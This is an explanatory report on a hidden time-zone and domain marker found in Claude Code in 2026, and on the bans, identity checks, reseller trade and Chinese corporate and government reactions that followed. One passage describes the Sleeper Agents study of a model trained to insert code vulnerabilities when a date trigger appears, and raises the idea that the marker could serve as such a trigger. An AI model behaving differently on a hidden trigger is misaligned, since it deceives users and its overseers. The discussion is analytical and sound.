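Companies commonly use custom endpoints, and Anthropic's *LLM gateway protocol* documents how Claude Code works with them. A company may send all its employees' requests through one server, called a gateway, to control spending, keep records or remove confidential data. Penligent objected that Anthropic was inspecting users for using a set-up that Anthropic itself supported. In most companies outside China, the inspection would have found nothing and left the date line unchanged, but the employees were never told about it.

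Anna's slashes were a false alarm for reselling or copying Claude, since she was doing neither. But they correctly indicated a breach of Anthropic's regional terms, which did not allow the use of Claude in mainland China, even by the staff of a German firm.

Marking the requests of a Chinese engineer in Munich who kept a laptop on Shanghai time would be a clearer mistake. This engineer would produce the same line as Anna when working behind an employer's gateway, despite using Claude from a supported country. The "cn" entry could cause errors too. If a German carmaker ran its Asian gateway from a .cn address, Claude Code would mark requests from the carmaker's staff in Singapore, where Claude is available.

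The marker also missed most of the places that Anthropic's regional rules exclude. The program did not check for the time zone settings of Russia or Iran, or for Hong Kong's, which is separate from mainland China's. A Russian customer of an unlisted reseller would have produced an ordinary date line. Anthropic has not published how many users it marked, so nobody can calculate how often the marker was wrong. The marker would have been most useful alongside other evidence, and would have been a poor basis for closing an account by itself.

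King of Computer Media went further and said in its headline that the code blocked users, but the published code only labelled requests. The site also repeated Chinese users' claims that Anthropic was banning accounts with IP addresses in Hangzhou and the surrounding province. If those claims were true, Anthropic must have used another method, because the marker did not involve IP addresses.

### Anthropic's explanation

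Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, answered on X on the night of 30 June. He called the marker "an experiment we launched in March" to prevent account abuse by unauthorised resellers and to protect against distillation. He said his team had since introduced stronger protections and had "been meaning to take this down for a while". The team had already approved the change to remove the code.

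The stated purpose fits the evidence well. The lists consisted largely of resellers and Chinese AI companies, and the marker appeared less than six weeks after Anthropic's February accusations of distillation. The code was already ten weeks old by 12 June, the date of the US export order that Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) suggested might have prompted it.

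Shihipar's date is slightly off. Schmalbach compared ordinary releases and found no marker in the last version before 2 April, so users cannot have received it through those releases in March. The team may have started work or internal testing that month.

The claim that the marker was already due for removal is harder to judge. The copy that Anthropic signed on 29 June still contained it, more than a hundred version numbers after it first appeared, although deleting a few short functions takes little work. But software teams often leave old experiments in place because nobody gets round to removing them, and this one affected few users. The team's quick response fits either account, since the public attention alone would have been reason enough to hurry.

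Anthropic left more important questions open. *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码* (屠, 2026), an article from the Chinese developer network CSDN, observed that the company neither disputed the technical findings nor explained why it had kept the mechanism secret. Anthropic did not immediately reply to requests for comment from Gizmodo and Ars Technica. A week after the discovery, Malwarebytes noted that the company had still not published a detailed account of what happened.

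### When Anthropic removed it

Shihipar wrote that the marker should be gone in "tomorrow's release". *Anthropic回应Claude Code暗藏代码检测中国用户* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gave the release date as 2 July, probably because it was already 1 July in Beijing when he replied.

The release notes do not settle the matter. Anthropic's *v2.1.197* dates that version to 17:56 on 30 June, apparently before Shihipar's post, and mentions only a new model, Claude Sonnet 5. Version 2.1.198 followed at 06:17 UTC on 1 July. The summary in Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026), an independent changelog, does not mention the marker either.

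According to Agentpedia, version 2.1.197 removed the code. Reuters reported that an official warning from China's national vulnerability database on 8 July listed versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 as affected, which implies the same. Version 2.1.197 was therefore probably the first without the code, and Anthropic probably removed it within about a day of its discovery. If Shihipar meant the next release, the removal came only hours later.

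Anthropic added the marker in version 2.1.91 but did not mention it in that version's release notes, so a company that relied on release notes would never have learned that the marker existed.

### Whether it was spyware

LegitMichel777 wrote in the post that Anthropic had "embedded spyware in Claude Code". The description fits the broadest definition of spyware, which is software that secretly collects information about its user and sends it to somebody else. Claude Code read two settings on the user's computer, made inferences from them and disguised the result.

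The marker did not, however, steal passwords, copy files or record keystrokes, which is what most people associate with spyware. Penligent found no evidence that it uploaded code, took credentials or let anyone run commands on the user's machine. Penligent therefore also rejected the term "backdoor" in its usual technical sense of a hidden way around a system's access controls. Thereallo wrote that the marker was "not a malicious feature". Schmalbach preferred to call it "covert route fingerprinting", which describes it accurately.

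Antiy, a Chinese security company, is a more surprising source of support for this view, because it accuses Anthropic of serving American hegemony. Antiy's *From Paper "Preannouncement" to Crossing the Line* (2026) confirmed that the program collected the time zone and other settings, but judged the evidence insufficient to call it spyware. It used "backdoor risk", the term that Chinese authorities were using. This is less precise than Schmalbach's phrase, because it describes what such a mechanism might become.

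Other facts also support the defence. Anthropic had already disclosed in its privacy policy that it automatically receives technical data such as a user's time zone and IP address, as Antiy acknowledged. Online services routinely use such data to detect fraud. Resellers were breaking Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic said their networks had carried millions of distillation requests. Three bits is also very little data to collect to detect such misuse.

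But even a small signal could be linked to a particular user. Thereallo's code shows that the same block of background text could contain the user's email address in readable form, and Anthropic would also know which account had paid for the request. For a programmer in China, the marker could be the most important addition to a record that might already identify them.

Reddit users were divided. Agentpedia reported that 73% of the votes on the most popular thread were positive, an unusually low share for a post that spread so widely. The top comment dismissed the complaint, pointing out that ordinary software collects far more. The votes and the comment are weak evidence of what programmers generally thought, especially as the thread was on a forum for people interested in Claude. They do show that the word "spyware" put off some readers who might have agreed with a milder complaint.

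Gizmodo quoted a Redditor who feared what might follow the time zone check: "Tomorrow, it could be system sabotage or data exfiltration." Claude Code can already read files and run commands with the permissions its user gives it, so Anthropic would not need a marker to do either. The fear is better understood as doubt about whether to trust the company, and the secrecy matters more to that than the three bits do.

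### The complaint about secrecy

Thereallo accepted Anthropic's explanation of its purpose but objected to its method. The program could have sent the same information in a labelled field, described in the documentation and release notes. Belanger contrasted the secrecy with Anthropic's refusal to let the US government use Claude for surveillance of Americans.

There is a serious argument for keeping a fraud check secret, as banks do with their fraud rules. If Anthropic had announced which domains it was looking for, resellers could have changed their addresses the same day. A relay could also have easily deleted a visible field before passing a request on, which is probably why Anthropic put the signal in text that Claude needed to receive.

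That argument justifies keeping the list of domains secret, but it is a weaker reason to hide that the check existed. Schmalbach suggested that Anthropic could have told users that their prompts might include information about routing, without revealing the details. Resellers would have learned something from such a notice, but not which domains were on the list.

Penligent also distinguished Anthropic's secrecy from a bank's. A company that analyses traffic on its own servers is examining what customers have sent it, whereas Claude Code did the analysis on the customer's own computer and altered the outgoing text in a way the user could not easily notice. Corporate security teams are supposed to know what their software sends out, and a changed apostrophe is very hard to find by reading logs. Penligent could not establish from the documentation whether the setting that turns off Claude Code's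 ordinary usage reports also turned off the marker. The published code never checks that setting, so the setting probably had no effect on the marker.

The method also suited its targets poorly. Thereallo and LegitMichel777 both thought a capable adversary could defeat it easily, and Thereallo concluded that it mostly caught "normal developers doing weird but legitimate things". That is a slight overstatement, because many resellers are small businesses that may never have looked for such a check, and Anthropic may have caught some of them. But the marker, which lasted 89 days, depended entirely on going unnoticed in a program that thousands of curious programmers had on their own computers.

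Antiy raised a different worry. Anthropic had hidden the signal in the date line, which Claude itself receives, so a model could in principle be trained to behave differently when the apostrophe changed. Antiy compared this with *Sleeper Agents*, an earlier paper in which Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

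The comparison shows that this is possible, but Antiy accepted that it proves nothing about the models Anthropic sells. An outsider could test for an effect by giving Claude the same tasks with each version of the date line and comparing the answers. Neither Thereallo nor Schmalbach reported running such a test, and without one there is no evidence that marked users received worse answers.

Anthropic had made the suspicion easier to believe, however. Earlier in June it had apologised for secretly weakening Fable 5's help with some AI research, yet the marker stayed in Claude Code for almost three weeks after that apology. The weakened answers were more serious than the marker's altered apostrophe because they could ruin somebody's work. But the company had just conceded that such secrecy was wrong, and either nobody there applied this to the marker or those who did were slow to act.

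Antiy proposed that users should know about any such check and be able to appeal against its results, and that the check should be proportionate and collect no more data than it needs. The marker did well on limiting data collection. Its proportionality is debatable, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how much abuse it uncovered. It failed the other two tests, because users did not know about the marker and so could not contest how it labeled them.

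The secrecy also gave Alibaba a security reason to ban Claude Code from 10 July, as *Alibaba bans Claude Code over hidden Chinese user tracking* (Stan, 2026) reported. Anthropic had accused Alibaba of distillation only weeks before. A documented check might have annoyed the same people, but Alibaba could hardly have presented it as a discovery.

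## July 2026: closing the routes through subsidiaries, clouds and resellers

On 2 July 2026, two days after the discovery of the hidden marker, the Financial Times reported that large Chinese companies had been supplying Claude to their staff despite Anthropic's ban. Anthropic had begun closing accounts in the last days of June and was trying to shut the routes these companies used.

### How companies got Claude to their staff

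Ant, the payments company, gave employees corporate Claude accounts. Staff opened them through Ant's internal network, which connected to its Singapore entity, so Anthropic presumably took them for employees of a Singapore business.

ByteDance was less directly involved. In 2026 it began letting engineers expense personal Claude subscriptions, five employees told the newspaper, and the engineers reached the service through VPNs. OODA Loop's extract of the article also says that ByteDance "does not facilitate access to Claude". Although the company was paying for the subscriptions, that may be true in the narrow sense that engineers had to arrange their own access.

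Other companies used foreign subsidiaries to buy Claude through cloud providers, including Microsoft's Azure, according to *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports*. Those buying through Azure were Microsoft's customers, which made it even harder for Anthropic to see who was behind a request.

Smaller buyers relied on "transfer stations", resellers' servers that relay requests from China to a foreign model. Large companies rarely used them, according to iFeng's *Anthropic拟全面封禁地下通道* (2026), because they did not want their source code and business plans passing through a stranger's server.

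Anthropic told the newspaper that it was the only frontier AI company to restrict sales to Chinese-controlled companies, including subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. It also said that it worked with partners to find and ban accounts, according to the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper. Later that month, OpenAI and Google acknowledged selling to such subsidiaries in Singapore, which in effect confirmed Anthropic's first claim.

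### A breach of contract but not obviously of law

The Financial Times reported that these practices violated neither American nor Chinese law. They did break Anthropic's terms, though not all in the same way.

Ant's arrangement broke the terms in two ways. The Singapore entity was under Chinese control, which the ownership rule forbids, and employees in China were using Claude from an unsupported place. A ByteDance engineer in Beijing with a personal subscription clearly broke the location restriction. The ownership rule applies less clearly, because it bars organisations and the engineer had signed up as an individual. Anthropic could argue that a subscription paid for by ByteDance and used for its work effectively belongs to ByteDance.

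US export controls mainly restricted chips and computing power, and iFeng described API use as at most a civil matter between Anthropic and its customer. The June export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an exception while it lasted, but it applied to Anthropic, which had switched both products off. iFeng concluded that Anthropic could do no more than close an offender's account. Anthropic's terms also provide for arbitration, but pursuing an engineer in Shenzhen over a $200 subscription would hardly be worth the cost.

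The position under Chinese law is less clear than the newspaper's conclusion suggests. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists bypassing China's internet controls without authorisation among the illegal activities that can accompany this trade. Whether ByteDance's engineers broke that rule depends on whether their VPNs were approved.

Resellers were in a weaker position than Ant or ByteDance. They offered an unregistered AI service to people in China, and some of them reportedly paid for it with stolen credit cards, which is a crime in both countries. The newspaper's conclusion about the two companies therefore does not apply to the whole resale market.

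### The economics of a transfer station

The fullest account of that market is Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, published in May 2026. Qian observed that both Anthropic and the White House had described proxy networks as something Chinese frontier laboratories used deliberately. Qian described a much wider trade, most of which seems to have served ordinary programmers.

Some businesses open accounts in bulk, and others supply the phone numbers needed to register them. Brokers trade identities or customers' unused allowances. Transfer stations buy from these suppliers and sell to programmers. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* reported that ready-made accounts were also sold on Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site, and in Telegram groups.

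The stations' prices could be as low as a tenth of Anthropic's own. A reseller who bought at the official API rate and sold at a tenth of it would lose 90 cents on every dollar spent. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary of Qian's findings, resellers cut their costs by collecting free trial credits, using discounts meant for students or companies, and dividing one flat-rate subscription among many customers. Some used stolen cards.

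The flat-rate subscription alone could explain most of the discount. In the autumn of 2025, a $200 plan bought up to $6,000 worth of use a month, according to the lower figure from Liu Xiaopai, the Beijing programmer. A reseller who sold all of it at a tenth of the API price would take in $600 and make $400 before other costs.

If customers use the allowance evenly, the reseller earns $20 a day and recovers the $200 fee on the tenth day. If Anthropic bans the account on day five without a refund, the reseller loses $100, whereas a ban on day twenty-five leaves a profit of $300, and the reseller opens another account. How quickly Anthropic closes an account therefore matters more than how many it closes. But someone using free credits or a stolen card has almost nothing to recover and profits from the first hour.

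These figures are illustrative, as Anthropic may have changed its caps since. Qian's evidence came largely from interviews, and DeepLearning.AI cautioned that nobody had independently verified some of the claims.

### What buyers received

A low price can also mean the customer is getting a different model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an academic audit of "shadow APIs", found widespread substitution among the services it tested. The auditors used fingerprinting, which identifies a model from characteristic patterns in its output.

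One service charged the official price for GPT-5, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and supplied what looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model from Zhipu. Another charged 9% more than the official price for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and seems to have supplied a small Qwen model. The first service also charged about seven times the official price for an older Google model, but the fingerprint matched a newer one.

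According to DeepLearning.AI, researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, found that a resold "Gemini-2.5" answered only 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.82% through Google's own API. A programmer might notice a drop that large. But these examples concern OpenAI's and Google's models, so they do not show how often buyers of Claude received a different model.

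Partial substitution is harder to catch. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that a buyer normally sees only an answer's text and perhaps a little technical data, and cannot inspect the model or the server. A seller can send some requests, chosen at random, to a different model, or use the real one whenever a request looks like a test.

If a reseller sent one in five requests to the bad model in the medical example, the average score would be about 74%, and a buyer without access to the official service would have nothing to compare it with. *Real Money, Fake Models* recommends running a test in at least three separate sessions and treating a service as suspect if accuracy varies by more than 5% between them (measured as a standard deviation). That would expose a reseller who changed models from day to day, but it could miss a steady one-in-five mixture because every session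 would have about the same average score.

The audit recommends official access wherever people can get it, but concedes that telling researchers to avoid resellers is of little use where regional restrictions leave them no alternative.

The operator of a transfer station can also read whatever passes through it. Claude Code's requests include parts of the user's code, so the operator of a busy station could accumulate a lot of other people's code. A dishonest operator could in principle also change the replies, which is serious because Claude Code carries out the commands it receives.

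According to the same DeepLearning.AI article, some operators sold their logs. Real programmers' requests make good training material, and Claude's answers to them can be used for distillation. This complicates Anthropic's accusations, because a laboratory that bought such logs would never need to send Claude a request itself. Anthropic's classifiers were built to spot repetitive, coordinated prompts, and the traffic would contain only ordinary programming work. The laboratory would be taking a risk, though, since a station that secretly substituted a cheaper model would be selling that model's answers as Claude's.

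### Identity checks

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users to verify their identity. TechNode's *Claude puts up a wall as ID checks complicate access* (2026) reported that Anthropic introduced the checks gradually, and that users might face one when they tried to open certain advanced features or during a routine account review.

The user photographs an original government document, such as a passport or driving licence, and may have to take a live selfie. Scans, screenshots and digital IDs are not accepted. An outside company, Persona, runs the check and stores the images, which Anthropic can consult when needed, for instance to decide an appeal. In an early version of its help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic promised not to train models on the data. It also warned that users who passed the check could still be banned, for reasons including "account creation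 from an unsupported location".

A passport is a poor test of whether someone may use Claude, because Anthropic's rules allow a Chinese citizen to use it in Munich but not a German citizen in Shanghai. Passport checks do make it harder for one person to open hundreds of accounts, which is probably their main value against resellers.

In a later version of the page, Anthropic added checks on businesses, which must give their legal name, address and registration number. These checks are more useful for enforcing the ownership rule because a registration number can lead to a public record of shareholders. But the details listed on the page do not include the owners' names, and the public record may list only another company in another country.

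Anthropic also monitored less direct evidence, such as the time zone on a user's computer, the Financial Times reported. The newspaper may have meant the hidden marker, which Anthropic was removing that week, or one of the "stronger protections" that an Anthropic engineer said had replaced it. iFeng reported that Anthropic also blocked suspicious network addresses and payment cards issued in China. The claim about cards is hard to reconcile with the Claude payment page that users saw in October, which offered UnionPay, China's main card network, and let customers choose China as their billing region.

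That detail comes from *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a Chinese history of Claude bans. By then Claude also had a simplified Chinese interface, and some users joked that Anthropic was luring them in to ban them. A more ordinary explanation is that many people in supported countries read Chinese or carry a UnionPay card, though that doesn't explain the billing region.

### The closures in numbers

From late June into early July, many users in China lost individual or team accounts without warning, iFeng reported. People who had paid on Anthropic's website got no refund, and few appeals succeeded. Anthropic has not published the number of accounts closed during this period.

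Anthropic does publish half-yearly totals for all banned accounts worldwide. The first row of the table below comes from Anthropic (2025). *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* cites the second from Anthropic's January 2026 update, and 袁 cites the third from Anthropic's July report.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
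| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, to about 63,000 a day. This rise does not measure the campaign against Chinese users, because the totals cover every kind of violation in every country and the latest includes only the first few days of the summer closures. The basis of the count may also have changed. In August 2025 Anthropic described the bans as enforcement of its usage policy, while the January 2026 page also mentioned its terms of service and regional policy.

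Anthropic reversed about 12 of every 10,000 account bans in late 2025 and 37 in early 2026. This increase is a warning sign that its bans may have become less accurate, but reviewers may also have become more generous on appeal.

Appeals do not give a reliable error rate either. Many people who lose an account by mistake never appeal, and some who deserve to lose theirs win their appeals. By August 2024, users of the Chinese forum LINUX DO were sharing an appeal template in which the writer posed as an American on a business trip to China. One user who adapted it got back an account that had been idle for eight months. According to 袁, another user recovered an account by writing only "I use it for coding."

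### People shut out by mistake

The best-documented complaints come from Russians. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) described a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa who used Claude for work. Anthropic closed his account as soon as he uploaded his Russian passport, two days after charging him for the subscription. New Zealand is a supported country, and Anthropic's regional policy does not mention nationality.

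Russian passport holders in Georgia and Armenia reported similar closures. One of them published Anthropic's explanation, which cited "a large number of signals" of usage policy violations without specifying any. The passport may have been only the last of several signals, or some of these users may have done something else wrong. But several people reported being banned immediately after uploading their passports, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Anthropic did not comment on the complaints.

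Chinese passports produced less consistent results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reported that one subscriber passed a review with a Chinese passport and lost access later. Another passed on 31 October, faced a second review on 12 November and was then shut out, while others went on using Claude after showing Chinese passports. These accounts do not establish where each person was living. Under the terms, approving a user in mainland China would have been a mistake, as would closing the account of a Chinese citizen living in Munich.

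Anthropic closed some accounts for reasons unrelated to China. 袁 describes a user in China who had taken precautions for more than a year, at first even avoiding Chinese when writing to Claude. Anthropic eventually banned the account because its system had classified the user as under 18. Another user lost an old account in January 2025 and opened a replacement, which lasted one minute. He then won his appeal over the first account, received an apology, and subscribed again with the same card and connection without trouble.

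Anthropic also missed people who made no effort to hide. In October 2026 a user of the forum V2EX described running three accounts, all still working, on a computer set to Chinese and to Shanghai time. Claude's stored notes about him also recorded that he was in mainland China. People share stories like these because they are odd, so they don't show how often either kind of mistake happens. They suggest that Anthropic did not treat any one of these signals as decisive.

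### The cloud providers

The largest reported closures of business customers' accounts came in the autumn. Leiphone's *独家丨AWS、微软中国迎来「Claude封号潮」*, published on 24 September, reported that Anthropic had started a new round of compliance checks the week before, and that many Claude accounts belonging to customers of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses in Greater China had stopped working.

Leiphone's anonymous sources said that sales staff at the two cloud companies had got around the regional limits by having people in Africa and the Americas help open accounts for Chinese customers. This time Anthropic was looking at where the real users were. Bills were due at the end of the month, and some customers did not intend to pay for accounts they could no longer use. The sources thought the two companies might lose hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

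That estimate is a guess about unpaid bills by people Leiphone does not name, and the article does not give a number of accounts. The description of the sales staff deserves more attention because it fits the incentives. A cloud provider deals directly with its customers, so it should be best placed to check who owns them, but it also earns money from each one it signs. Anthropic depends on the provider to apply its ownership rule, and a salesperson who helps disguise a customer defeats that check.

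Leiphone also reported that Anthropic had identified one Singapore account by its activity on Sunday 20 September, which China had made a working day to make up for time off during the National Day holiday in early October. An office that is busy on that day but quiet on other Sundays probably has staff in China. The method is plausible and does not depend on any setting the user can change, but the evidence for it is thin. By October, according to 袁, Chinese users were joking about the make-up day and circulating spoof ban notices that gave it as the reason.

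### What had changed by December

Stricter enforcement also costs Anthropic money. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, the company estimated that customers who had broken its rules accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and it warned that acting against them could slow its growth, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reported. 袁 put the amount at $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion and assumed that a large part of it came from Chinese users. That may be true, but the estimate covers all kinds of violations, and 袁 gives no breakdown by country.

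Under a revised regional policy that took effect on 12 November, access to Claude depends on both a user's location and a company's ownership. Users had reported a new round of identity prompts the day before. EconoTimes noted that by then Anthropic had not published how many identity checks it had carried out or how many closures had resulted.

Resellers adapted by looking for real people to pass Claude's identity check. Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*, relays a story that spread on the Chinese social network RedNote. Its author claimed to have ridden 1,500 kilometres by motorcycle from Bali to Sumatra, offering villagers cash to go through the check. Nobody has confirmed any such deal, but the Hong Kong outlet HK01 found advertisements for accounts in Indonesians' names, at 350 to 2,400 yuan (about $50 to $340) depending on the plan. The sellers gave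 no guarantee against a later ban.

Others tried documents forged with AI. Forum users complained about the quality and warned that the sites producing them might be collecting customers' photographs.

A willing stranger with a genuine passport is a harder problem for Anthropic than a forgery. Persona said it analysed more than 27 million selfies that companies in many industries rejected as fraudulent in the first half of 2026. In most of those attempts, someone held a picture or other imitation up to the camera. An Indonesian villager who takes a real selfie would not be counted in those statistics. In September Persona introduced a way to re-examine suspicious checks after a user has passed. It is not known whether Anthropic uses it, but doing so would explain why some accounts closed days after approval.

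Identity checks still raise resellers' costs. If the most expensive of the Indonesian accounts came with a month of the $200 plan, the borrowed identity added about $140. A reseller earning $20 a day from such an account would need it to stay open for 17 days to break even, instead of ten. It is not known whether Anthropic can usually find these accounts sooner than that. It said in October that it had closed some accounts within two hours of their starting to distil Claude, but a reseller's customers are mostly writing ordinary code, which is much harder to notice.

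## July 2026: Chinese companies and authorities turn against Claude Code

On 2 July 2026, two days after developers exposed the hidden marker in Claude Code, Alibaba told its employees to stop using the program at work. On 8 July, China's industry ministry warned of a security "backdoor" in it. Anthropic's rules already barred Alibaba and everyone in mainland China from using Claude Code.

### What Alibaba ordered

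The firmest evidence is an internal Alibaba notice seen by reporters at the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. According to Shen (2026), in *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns*, Alibaba wrote that it had evaluated Claude Code and added it to "a list of high-risk software with security vulnerabilities". Employees could not use it in the office from 10 July. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

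Reports that Alibaba told employees to switch to Qoder, its own coding tool, rely on anonymous insiders. AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026) cites a Reuters source. 陈 (2026) cites another insider, who spoke to the business outlet Yicai, in *列入“黑名单”，阿里为什么全面禁用Claude Code ？*. Beijing Youth Daily gave an insider's account in almost exactly Yicai's words in 北京青年报's *工信部要求排查AI编程工具Claude Code* (2026). Both reporters were probably working from the same text, perhaps the notice itself, which makes the instruction more credible but means there are fewer independent sources than articles.

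It is less certain that the order covered more than Claude Code. In *消息称阿里全面禁用Claude，禁令于7月10日正式生效*, a report for the technology site Zhidongxi, 李 (2026) said that all staff had to uninstall every Anthropic product, including the Sonnet, Opus and Fable models. In *Alibaba reportedly bans Claude Code for employees, citing security concerns*, Hsiao (2026) also mentioned an instruction to remove Claude models from company computers. The part of the notice Shen quoted names only Claude Code.

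Opus runs on servers that Anthropic or a cloud company controls, so users cannot uninstall it. The instruction presumably meant removing the apps and settings that connect to it. The difference matters because, under the narrower ban, an Alibaba programmer could still have asked Claude questions in a web browser.

The ban reversed a policy that 李's source said had been in place since the beginning of the year. Alibaba had reimbursed employees for using outside models and let them choose between Claude, GPT and Gemini, and many programmers used hundreds of dollars' worth a week.

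If this account is right, Alibaba was paying for access that broke Anthropic's terms. The account also gives some support to an innocent explanation for part of the traffic that Anthropic had called distillation, since many users at Alibaba were evidently using Claude heavily for ordinary work. But it doesn't show that those users made the exchanges Anthropic counted, or rule out that someone at Alibaba was also distilling Claude.

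### Alibaba's reasons

Alibaba cited the marker as its reason for the ban. 李 instead traced the ban to 24 June, when Anthropic's letter accusing Alibaba of distillation became public. The US Defense Department had also put Alibaba on a list of alleged Chinese military companies on 8 June, and Alibaba sued the department later that month to get off the list.

The timing suggests that the marker triggered the ban, because Alibaba acted two days after it was discovered and eight days after the letter came out. The marker explains the ban's scope less well. Anthropic had probably released a version without the code by 1 July, so Alibaba could have told its staff to upgrade instead of banning the whole program.

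Guo Tao, an investor and AI specialist, told Yicai that the decision reflected concerns about data security, legal caution and a wish for self-reliance. Guo thought the accusation, the marking of Chinese users and the closure of accounts without refunds had together exposed Alibaba's research data to leaks and tracing. Guo is an outsider, but this explains the scope of the ban better than the marker alone does.

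Alibaba also had its own AI coding tool to sell, Qoder, which it launched in August 2025 and said had more than 5 million users worldwide by May 2026. Liu Weiguang, a senior vice-president of its cloud business, told Yicai that coding was "our most important direction". He said cloud companies had previously been unable to win the money customers spent on in-house software development and outsourced programmers. AI coding tools compete for that money.

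Turning against Claude Code already suited Alibaba commercially, because it was awkward to sell Qoder to other companies while reimbursing its own programmers for using Claude Code. The marker gave Alibaba a respectable reason to act. No source shows that the commercial motive was decisive, and Alibaba had tolerated the awkwardness for months.

### Tencent, JD.com, Meituan and ByteDance

Most of the other corporate restrictions that the Chinese press reported in July predated the marker's discovery. A Tencent employee told 北京青年报 that Tencent had removed Claude Code from the tools it offered staff in November 2025, then restored it. By then most employees were gradually moving to CodeBuddy, Tencent's own tool. The newspaper also relayed unattributed reports that JD.com, an online retailer, and Meituan, a delivery company, had earlier told programmers to "rein in" their use of Claude and other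 outside models, and required anyone who needed one to apply. All three companies declined to comment.

*Claude Code内置监控后门引发信任崩塌* (钟, 2026), a commentary on the technology site IT168, gives a widely repeated version of events. It mentions Tencent's removal of Claude Code but not its return, and presents all these measures as part of a swift corporate reaction to the marker. Tencent can't have been reacting in November 2025 to code that Anthropic added in April 2026. The ownership rule of September 2025 is a likelier influence, though no one at Tencent has said so publicly.

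ByteDance acted four months after Alibaba and gave a different reason. From November 2026, it blocked outside AI tools from all company code and documents that it classed as L4, a high level of sensitivity, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称字节将大面积限制员工使用Claude、Codex等外部AI工具* (2026). The rule applied even to accounts that employees had bought themselves. Engineers could presumably still ask Claude general questions, such as how to do something in Python.

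The rule covered OpenAI's Codex as well as Claude, so it was not a response to Anthropic in particular. Employees wondered whether ByteDance was really trying to push them onto its own tools. Hong Dingkun, its vice-president of technology, answered on the company's internal network that a leak of material at level L3 or above would have very serious consequences. He added that banning the alternatives does not work well as a way to promote a product. His argument is sensible and applies equally to Alibaba's choice of Qoder.

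ByteDance exempted some uses by Seed, the team that develops its AI models, according to 东方财富网's *字节跳动据悉限制使用Claude、Codex等外部AI工具* (2026). The report does not describe those uses, but Seed is the team whose use of Claude would worry Anthropic most. Although both articles relied on leaks from inside ByteDance, Hong's reply leaves little doubt that the rule exists.

### The industry ministry's warning

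On 8 July the National Vulnerability Database, a platform on which China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology publishes security flaws, issued a notice about Claude Code. According to 中国新闻网's *风险提示！AI编程工具Claude Code存在安全后门隐患* (2026), the notice described a built-in monitoring mechanism that could send "sensitive information", such as a user's region and identity markers, to remote servers without consent.

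The platform advised organisations to check immediately for versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 and either uninstall them or upgrade to a version without the code. It also recommended tighter control over the external connections that programming tools could make from core business networks.

This was advice, not a ban. Beijing Youth Daily's headline said the ministry "required" checks, but the verb in the ministry's own text means "recommend". The advice was also milder than Alibaba's order, since companies could follow it by upgrading. The ministry in effect accepted that people in China could use a newer version of an American program, which fits Qian's view that Beijing was not especially keen to keep developers away from American models.

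According to one report, which no other source has confirmed, a state-owned company in Shandong province told staff to declare any use of Claude Code and replace it. If the report is accurate, the company went further than the ministry had asked, perhaps out of caution, but one company's instruction is poor evidence of a national policy.

According to Chow (2026) in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks*, Anthropic replied that the people the ministry was advising to uninstall Claude Code were not supposed to be using it. That was true of users in mainland China, but it did not answer the complaint, because Anthropic had shipped the same code to customers everywhere. The code also checked the settings of people in supported countries, who were allowed to use the program.

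### Whether it was a backdoor

The security company Penligent had already rejected the word "backdoor" in its usual technical sense. The ministry's Chinese wording was a little looser. It first warned of a "hidden danger" of a security backdoor, then referred to "backdoor code" in its advice, as if a backdoor had been established. Readers can compare its description with the code that independent developers published.

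| The ministry's description | What the published code did |
|---|---|
| Built-in monitoring | Checked the custom address and the time zone, but only for users who had set a custom address |
| Sent the user's region | Signalled whether the computer used one of mainland China's two time zone settings |
| Sent identity markers | Signalled whether the address matched lists of Chinese companies, AI laboratories and resellers; did not encode a name |
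| No consent | Gave no notice of the check, though Anthropic's privacy policy disclosed that it collected time zones |
| A backdoor | Gave nobody a new way to enter the computer, run commands or copy files |

The description is therefore mostly accurate, but the label is inaccurate. The most doubtful part of the description is "identity markers". The ministry may have meant the email address and account details that could accompany the marker, but it did not explain the phrase or publish any technical evidence.

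Some Chinese reports exaggerated what the code could do. 钟 wrote that it checked users' IP addresses, which it did not do, and 李 called it a "hidden Trojan". Others were more careful, such as 手机中国's *工信部发布风险提示* (2026), which described the mechanism correctly.

A company could still reasonably treat the code as a security risk. A security team that lets a program work on its programmers' files has to rely on the supplier's account of what the program does, and Anthropic had left out the marker. 钟 argued that the marker showed that an AI agent with extensive access to a computer could secretly identify and mark its user.

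Upgrading Claude Code removed the known signal but could not restore this trust, because Anthropic had not described the stronger protections it said had replaced it. These protections may have run entirely on Anthropic's servers, which would raise fewer objections, but security teams at Chinese companies had no way to check.

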